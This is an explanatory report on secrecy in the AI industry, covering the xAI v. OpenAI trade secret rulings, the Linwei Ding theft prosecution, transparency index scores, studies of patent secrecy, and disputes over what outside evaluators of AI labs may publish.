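xAI brought its main claim against OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal statute of 2016. It had to show that OpenAI itself had misappropriated a secret, by acquiring, using or disclosing it. Acquiring a secret counts only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. Courts may also hold a company responsible if it induces someone else to steal, or if its employees use stolen secrets in their work. Hiring a person who knows a secret does not, by itself, meet any of these tests.

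Some states make an exception called inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for several months. Although nobody had shown that he had taken documents, the court upheld the order because he could hardly have done the job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans.

Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that California rejects this approach. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the approach would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which California has refused to enforce against employees since 1872. The federal statute similarly prevents courts from blocking someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows.

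The courts are cautious because it is hard to separate a firm's secrets from a worker's general skill. An engineer who has learned to recognise when a training run is becoming unstable can use that skill anywhere. The exact settings that xAI used at each stage of training Grok 4 would be a secret, even if the engineer had memorised them. Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify, and it can spare a competitor many expensive experiments. A new hire could pass it on simply by objecting to ideas that had failed at the old firm. Some courts treat knowledge of failures as a secret, but a former employer would rarely find out that anyone had used it.

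### Why the judge dismissed the case twice

OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case before the two sides had exchanged evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim. The rulings therefore do not settle whether Li took anything or whether OpenAI received anything.

Lin first ruled on 24 February 2026, after xAI had amended its complaint once. She wrote, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*). She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarized her conclusion as xAI having sued the wrong party.

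| How OpenAI might have been liable | What xAI relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| It induced the theft | Departures close together, one recruiter, Signal messages, and downloads during job talks | Any request for secrets, or any job offer that depended on them |
| It acquired or used the secrets itself | Staff who had taken files and then accepted jobs at a direct competitor | Any sign that the files had reached OpenAI or its systems |
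| It was responsible for its employees' acts | The copying by Li and Fraiture | Any use of the secrets by someone working for OpenAI |

xAI's early success against Li made the last of these harder to establish. Because the restraining order had kept him out of OpenAI, as Tishler points out, xAI could not argue that he had used its code there. Fraiture did join OpenAI, but xAI's own account was that he had deleted his copy before he started.

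Lin gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she held that it should have looked into the facts properly before suing.

Lin dismissed the amended complaint, which focused on Li's presentation, on 15 June. She held that asking candidates about their previous work was routine and did not by itself suggest that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise, she reasoned, an employer might be sued whenever it asked such a question, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she also found xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in the presentation.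 This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint, because she thought another attempt would be "futile".

Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge found xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI *knowingly* obtained or used confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* describes the ruling less exactly, as meaning that passively receiving information is not misappropriation. A company that receives a secret it never asked for can still be liable if it has reason to know the secret was stolen.

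On 13 July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that xAI had sued to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). To get the money, OpenAI must show that xAI acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI's case was weak.

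### Plaintiffs with better evidence

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, did far better against Uber. It accused Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, of downloading about 14,000 confidential files shortly before he resigned in January 2016. Levandowski founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber agreed to buy that August. Waymo sued in February 2017. A year later, a few days into the trial, Uber settled. It promised not to use Waymo's confidential information and gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, or roughly an eighth of the $1.9 billion or so that Waymo estimated it had lost.

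Both xAI and Waymo alleged downloads, but Waymo could connect them to Uber, which helps explain the difference in outcome. Uber had bought Levandowski's company and put him in charge of the same kind of work, and before completing the purchase it had received an investigator's report that he still had Google files. A supplier also accidentally copied Waymo into an email containing a drawing of one of Uber's circuit boards, which looked much like Waymo's own. Even so, Uber denied that the files had ever reached its systems, and Waymo might have lost at trial.

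A plaintiff without direct evidence of copying, such as a leaked email, can sometimes rely on how fast a rival caught up. Beck Reed Riden discuss a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving company, accused its former chief executive of helping to found a competitor using its code. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a second former employee had left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, which it would have needed to do to use WeRide's code. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

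That argument would be much harder to make about a language model. The leading labs release better models every few months, and DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests about four months after o1 came out, apparently without using stolen files.

Beck Reed Riden add that even the developers of these models cannot fully explain how they work, so a plaintiff might never trace a stolen file to a particular ability. This probably overstates the difficulty. Lawyers can search the company's code, change history and internal messages for evidence that engineers used a file, without interpreting the model. The model's opacity matters more for damages, which depend on how much the file helped. xAI's immediate problem was that it could not begin such a search until its complaint had survived a motion to dismiss.

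Apple may get further with its suit against OpenAI, filed in the same court on 10 July 2026 over plans for consumer devices. Apple claims, according to The Next Web, that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice-president, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions when they came for interviews. If so, a senior OpenAI executive asked directly for secrets, an allegation Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. Apple also says that one engineer kept his work laptop after leaving and used it to download confidential documents. In October a judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on an accelerated schedule, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

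OpenAI has since made a similar complaint. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee gave Apple files about an unreleased AI product.

### What California gains from job moves

In a 1999 article, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where such agreements were enforceable. Each firm would like to stop its own staff from leaving, but all of them benefit when engineers carry know-how around the region. California's rule protects that shared benefit by preventing any one firm from holding its staff to a non-compete. xAI itself benefited from this movement of staff when it recruited its founders from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

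Later evidence supports part of this argument. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer workers in California's clusters changed employers more often than those in clusters elsewhere. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than workers elsewhere, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-compete agreements nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

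Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested whether AI know-how travels with staff. From 460 million US job records covering 2010 to 2023, they identified about 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions. For each of 3,502 public companies they then calculated

A company's AI pool is the sum of AI workers' share of staff at each firm it hired from, weighted by that firm's share of the company's AI hires.

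If a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI and one from a firm where 2% do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. Wang and colleagues estimate that this pool contributes about 0.5% to productivity. In their equation, that means a company with twice the pool had sales about 0.35% higher with the same staff, capital and materials.

The effect is small, although earlier studies found an effect of only 2% to 3% for information technology staff, who were about ten times as numerous. It may also arise because better companies hire from better places. To address this, the study used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect hiring but should not affect sales directly. The effect was in the same direction, but the estimates changed so much in size that the study drew conclusions only about direction.

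They also concluded that the gains came mainly from hiring from "flat" organisations with few layers of management. That finding is doubtful, because they measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels. A company with 60,000 staff and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 staff and three levels scores 20. The measure may largely reflect the size of the previous employer.

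A second study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tracked AI workers' moves between firms using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers from other firms made 73.0% of these hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Yet only about 73% of the firms at the centre of the US network of these moves kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network for other workers. When a firm moved one standard deviation closer to the centre, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for the number of AI workers it employed. Investors may be responding to the know-how that new staff bring, but promising companies also attract both staff and investors.

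Neither study can separate general skill from confidential information, and their data end in 2022 and 2023, just as the leading labs were becoming more secretive. Job moves probably matter more now. Competitors could read about Google's main methods when it published them, but they have few ways to learn a method that a lab keeps secret other than hiring its staff.

### What firms do instead of suing

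The simplest way to keep a secret is to pay the people who know it to stay. xAI had offered Li and Fraiture "millions of dollars" in cash and shares, according to OpenAI's motion. Companies usually hand over such shares in instalments, so an engineer with an $8 million grant spread evenly over four years who leaves after one gives up $6 million, which a competitor must then match. Some competitors can afford to, and Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Retention pay therefore works best against poorer rivals, and it makes secrecy much more expensive than relying on legal protection alone.

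Employers can also delay the move through garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned is still paid but does no work. Fraiture was on garden leave from xAI when he allegedly deleted its code. California employers cannot use this to hold anyone for long, because the employee can usually quit before the leave ends. Britain is more permissive, and in April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had non-compete agreements of up to a year with some of its London staff, whom it kept paying during that time. After a year, much of what a researcher knew could be public or out of date. But the researcher loses a year of work, and a lab known for such terms may find it harder to recruit.

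Firms also try to keep other companies' secrets out. OpenAI says it makes new employees agree not to bring in or use confidential information from previous employers. The agreement costs almost nothing and helps protect OpenAI in court, but employees still remember what they learned in earlier jobs.

Finally, a lab can let fewer people see each method, though this makes it harder for its researchers to help one another. Loose controls can also weaken a lab's later lawsuit. OpenAI accused xAI of having staff discuss work in personal messaging apps on their own phones, and of continuing to send company information to some of them after they left. If that is true, a court might doubt that xAI took the "reasonable measures" that trade secret law requires.

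## Copied files: the prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, so a firm whose employee copies its files does not have to rely on a civil lawsuit like xAI's. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of taking company documents about AI supercomputers while he was trying to start a business in China. The judge later threw out half the convictions and sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. There is no sign that anyone built a working system from the files. But Ding copied them for almost a year, and Google did not discover how much he had taken until eight months after he stopped.

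### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train one large model. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, from his work laptop to a personal online account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

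The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists secrets about Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The list does not include the design of any AI model, so a competitor could have learned from these documents how to run a huge training job efficiently, but not how to design the model.

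Ding was looking for another job when he began copying files. In May 2022 he took a call from the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and uploaded 129 files, according to The Wire China. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. By the time the chairman asked him in August to tell Rongshu's programmers about Google's internal document library, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 of the documents. He preferred to wait until he was back in China, explaining that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. That is true of general know-how, but specific secrets remain confidential after an employee leaves.

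In early 2023 Ding and the chairman looked for investors in an AI supercomputer business, without success. Ding left Rongshu in April and later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In November MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that trains and funds start-ups, agreed to take a 7% stake. A few days later Ding, who was still a Google employee, told an audience in Beijing that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he had asked a former intern to swipe Ding's badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

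### How Google found out

Google's security staff first noticed a problem in early December 2023, when they saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. That month Ding downloaded the trade secrets from his online account to his own computer.

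On 29 December someone told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Investigators then found hundreds of uploads in the activity logs from Ding's laptop. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024 and took his passport.

The tip came 19 months after the first uploads. Google had missed most of the theft until Ding's own publicity gave him away, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it. A more discreet thief might have escaped notice altogether. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that other defendants had behaved similarly, but "not quite as blatantly".

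### Two offences in one statute

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven, one for each category of secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and cover copying a trade secret without permission. They differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended.

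| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the defendant meant or knew would benefit | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic advantage | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not part of the offence | The defendant must intend it or know it will happen |
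| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
| Judge, August 2026 | Acquitted on all seven | Upheld all seven |

Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, arguing that no foreign government had organised the theft and that he had given nothing to one. Chhabria refused. He wrote that a government need not have sponsored the theft, and that the thief need not have handed anything over if he meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, Courthouse News reported. But Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to help China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

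At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. If the jury had accepted this argument, every large AI firm would have had reason to worry, because engineers can't build a supercomputer without sharing documents. The jurors took three hours to convict on all 14 counts. Their verdict sets no precedent, but it suggests that a company can give thousands of workers access to a document and still persuade a jury that it took reasonable measures to protect it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Chhabria refused to order a new trial in June 2026 and deferred only the question of whether Ding intended to benefit China's government.

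### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

An FBI official had called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Chhabria overturned that conviction on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, ruling that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government.

The main difficulty was timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of links to the Chinese state came from the following autumn. That autumn Ding met representatives of a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials from a government technology zone in Chongqing. He also applied to a government programme that recruits experts from abroad, and promised to help China reach an international standard in computing power. At a hearing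 in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022, but the only Chinese company he is known to have dealt with that month was Rongshu, a private start-up.

Prosecutors also relied on Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he did have contacts with state bodies. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that this download was itself a theft.

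The judge also doubted what the autumn meetings proved. He wrote that by then Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). This reasoning is much easier to dispute than the argument about timing. A supplier who sells a government a better supercomputer benefits that government, even if he cares only about the money, and knowing that the theft will have this effect is enough for a conviction.

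*United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) points out that Ding's incompetence also helped him. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description is hard to reconcile with a plan to strengthen a foreign state.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions. In the government's appeal, the court will ask the same question as Chhabria did and must read the evidence in the government's favour, although The Next Web calls the standard demanding. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

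### A sentence of almost a year

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. The one-day reduction may matter more than the fine because Ding is a Chinese citizen, and under US immigration law a sentence of a year or more for theft can make deportation almost impossible to avoid.

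Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for defendants who caused or intended larger financial losses. Prosecutors based their case on the loss Ding intended. His lawyers replied that Google had lost nothing, and asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They cited Chhabria's findings that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going. Those findings probably explain much of the sentence.

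There is a reasonable case that the sentence was too lenient. Ding copied files for 11 months and lied to Google's investigator. Prosecutors said he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference for MiraclePlus. They also told the jury that the documents would let him skip much of the design work Google had spent a decade on. Basing a sentence on results also favors defendants who fail, even though Google ran the same risk whether or not Ding could run a company well.

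On the other hand, a sentence based on the value of Google's decade of work would have punished Ding for a loss that never happened. The government proved that he took the files and boasted about what he could do, but not that he used them.

Ding's sentence is short compared with those other engineers have received, especially for someone convicted on seven counts after a trial. Anthony Levandowski, whose downloads led to Waymo's suit against Uber, pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret. In 2020 he was sentenced to 18 months, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay Waymo about $756,000, according to the Justice Department. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of the sentence. Another California engineer, surnamed Gong, received nearly four years, the department reported, for a theft that prosecutors described as part of a long effort to help China's military.

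### What a competitor could have gained

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or even that he had opened them after uploading them. The closest thing to a disclosure was a demonstration video for MiraclePlus in which prosecutors said Ding explained technology that Google had built. A MiraclePlus executive watched the video. Besides Ding, Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

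Even a capable competitor might have struggled to use much of the material. Many of the documents concerned Google's own chips, but the business plan Ding drew up at Rongshu called for Nvidia chips. A recruiter had already told him that one Chinese company thought Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's systems were so self-contained. The documents about graphics chips would have been easier to apply.

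A training method is easier to carry away. DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps, which a good engineer could memorise and another lab could run on its own chips. So the small damage in Ding's case is little comfort to a lab that wants to protect an algorithm. Stealing an algorithm might leave no uploads to find, and a competitor could use it within weeks.

### Deterrence, and sanctions on the investors

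For an engineer tempted to do the same, the financial penalty is small compared with the possible reward. MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for a 7% stake, which would make Zhisuan worth about $4.3 million on paper. That is more than 20 times what Ding must pay in restitution and fines, by Miller's figures. But he also lost his career at Google and spent two and a half years as a defendant, which would deter most well-paid engineers.

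A longer sentence might not have added much deterrence. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the punishment, and for 19 months Ding's chance of being caught looked low. He was also preparing to move to China for good. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so if he had left before the FBI took his passport, he might never have been tried.

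The US government can still penalise companies it cannot bring to court. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law it had first applied that February against a Russian dealer in stolen software tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions freeze any property the five hold in the United States and prohibit almost all transactions with them. They also bar Americans from making significant investments in the five, according to the official notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

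These measures will hardly hurt Zhisuan, which never had much of a business. They could seriously hurt MiraclePlus, which funds many other start-ups and may need foreign investors and banks. The State Department said that MiraclePlus had given financial or other support connected to the theft, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). That claim fits poorly with the criminal case, in which prosecutors alleged that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus to get its backing. The department did not have to prove its claim to a jury. Rongshu, which was recruiting Ding when he began copying, is not among the five sanctioned firms.

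The US sanctions on five Chinese firms tied to Ding give Chinese investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, which a prison sentence for one engineer did not. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious," promised "necessary measures" in response, and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The trial produced no evidence that Ding's files had contributed to that progress.

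## What withholding costs researchers, customers and outside evaluators

The controls that stop an engineer from taking a method to a competitor also keep it from people who have no wish to compete. A university researcher cannot build on a technique that only one company knows, and a safety expert who sees it may not be free to say so. These losses are hard to measure because they are mostly work that nobody did. The best evidence that they are real comes from studies of patents. The figures on AI firms are striking but need careful reading.

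### A falling score for transparency

Since 2023 a group of university researchers has scored developers on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models such as GPT or Claude that people adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025. It has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company might disclose. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and nine on computing. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, partly using an AI agent.

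The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Nearly half of the fall in the average score came from adding four companies to the index in 2025, not from companies becoming more secretive. Those four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The nine companies that the researchers had also scored the year before averaged about 49.

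Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also set stricter criteria for several indicators to make sure that disclosures were useful, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and scored lower. The 2024 average was unusually high because companies had earned many points by revealing new information in their reports to the index. In 2025 only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write such a report, down from 74%.

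Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025, although it is still one of the most open companies. Six firms, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found a similar pattern among the systems that took the most resources to build. For several of them, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size, training code or training time. OpenAI had published the parameter count and dataset size for GPT-3.

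The index is a better measure of accountability than of shared technical knowledge. DeepSeek scored 32, a third of IBM's total, although other developers learned more about training a reasoning model from its R1 paper than from anything OpenAI had published. The indicators also cover matters such as energy use, instructions for data workers and rules for users. These are important to the public, but a company could disclose all of them without revealing any new technique.

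### What customers cannot check

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, according to Wan and colleagues. This makes published scores hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 40 of them were in a model's training data. The model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the others, so it scores 38 + 36, or 74. A competing model trained on none of the questions scores 70. A customer who compares the two scores will choose the first model, even though the second does ten percentage points better on new questions.

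A large business can protect itself by writing its own tests, and it may be able to demand information before it buys. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. This may be because customers pressed them, or because these companies, apart from Amazon, are not racing to build the most capable models and so have fewer valuable methods to hide. Individual consumers can't run large tests and have little bargaining power.

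Secrecy can also harm people who never chose to use a system, such as job applicants screened by one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that companies can use trade secrecy to hide bias or poor work, and should not decide alone what to disclose. They propose giving different information to different audiences. For example, if a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, its owner could publish those figures without telling competitors how it works. A regulator could then require an explanation and, if necessary, further disclosure.

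Cofone and Strandburg also think the law could usually require companies to disclose key design parameters and the characteristics of the training data without harming innovation. That seems reasonable for a hiring tool but is harder to accept for a frontier lab, because OpenAI withheld these details for competitive reasons when it released GPT-4.

### How rarely AI companies publish

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and several colleagues posted a preprint on 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, according to a report in Science quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. Together the companies produced one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the group's citations.

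The study covers only privately held firms, so it leaves out Google, one of the largest publishers of AI research. It also does not count blog posts or technical reports, which labs often use to describe new models. The main finding concerns companies that have never published, so it does not show a decline in publishing. Many of the 317 firms probably sell products built on other firms' models and have few discoveries to report.

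If one company accounts for nearly 40% of the citations, its decision to withhold a method may matter more than the fact that 160 or so firms have never led a paper. Many of those citations are probably to work from the years when OpenAI still explained how it built its main models.

### Secrecy orders and earlier publication of patents

Economists have studied cases in which the government changed how secret inventions were, regardless of what their owners wanted. These cases give a better idea of what research people would have done if they had known more, which can't be determined by counting disclosures.

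During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many of them in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order suspended examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders reduced later inventions that built on the secret ones and made the secret ones harder to bring to market. Companies that received orders also moved their patenting into other fields, a shift still visible in 1960. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

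A frontier lab's secrecy should do less harm than wartime secrecy in one respect, because the lab can still sell products that use its hidden method. Outsiders who might have improved the method are in much the same position as outsiders were during the war. Gross's results also suggest that secrecy can change the direction of research for far longer than the secret lasts.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), by Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, examines a change toward earlier disclosure. Until a 1999 law took effect, a US patent application stayed secret unless the patent office granted it. The law made most applications public after 18 months, about two years earlier on average. European applications were already published at 18 months, so the economists could compare US patents with European "twins" covering the same inventions.

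The data showed that after the change, US patents received more citations from later inventors and received them sooner. Comparing them with their European twins helps separate the effect of earlier publication from whatever else was happening in the field. In an invented example, if average citations rose from five to seven for the US patents and from four to five for their twins, earlier publication would account for one of the two extra US citations.

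Inventors also seem to have wasted less effort after the law. Nearly identical patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Publicly traded companies that had faced longer delays also increased their research spending. A delay one standard deviation longer was associated with a 4% increase.

Duplication could be very expensive in AI. In the earlier example, ten training ideas cost $5 million each to test, and one is known to work. A lab searching alone spends $27.5 million on average, so five labs that keep their results secret will spend $137.5 million. If the five search in parallel and the first to succeed publishes at once, they will need about 2.2 rounds of tests on average, costing about $55 million in total. DeepSeek spared other developers some of this expense by describing its failures too.

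The 1999 law is an imperfect guide to AI, however, because inventors who disclosed under it could still get a patent. A lab that publishes a training method has little protection if it can't detect who is using the method, so it may spend less on research. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is also much shorter than the two-year delay that the law removed, so the greater loss probably comes from papers that never appear.

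### What outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators test a lab's models and check its safety claims. A lab can show them its secrets under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, but publishing those secrets would end it. Labs therefore have a reason to give evaluators generous access while strictly limiting what they can publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside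 one lab would take information to another.

The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second would protect secrets, but an evaluator who has seen inside only one lab will find it hard to judge whether its practices are unusually poor.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies held to strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret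 details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not publish all the relevant information itself because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

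Redactions had mattered little in METR's earlier work on Anthropic. METR (2026) listed five redactions in a March review, four of them made to protect intellectual property. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out later, under terms that predated the new arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal risk report.

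METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

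Greater access probably led to heavier redaction, because an evaluator inside the company sees many more trade secrets than one who reads only a risk report. The subject mattered too, since evidence about the pace of a lab's research inevitably includes details of that research. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings had told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider crucial intellectual property.

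METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. This makes the redactions more troubling, because readers must rely on METR's judgment about a question on which other experts might have disagreed.

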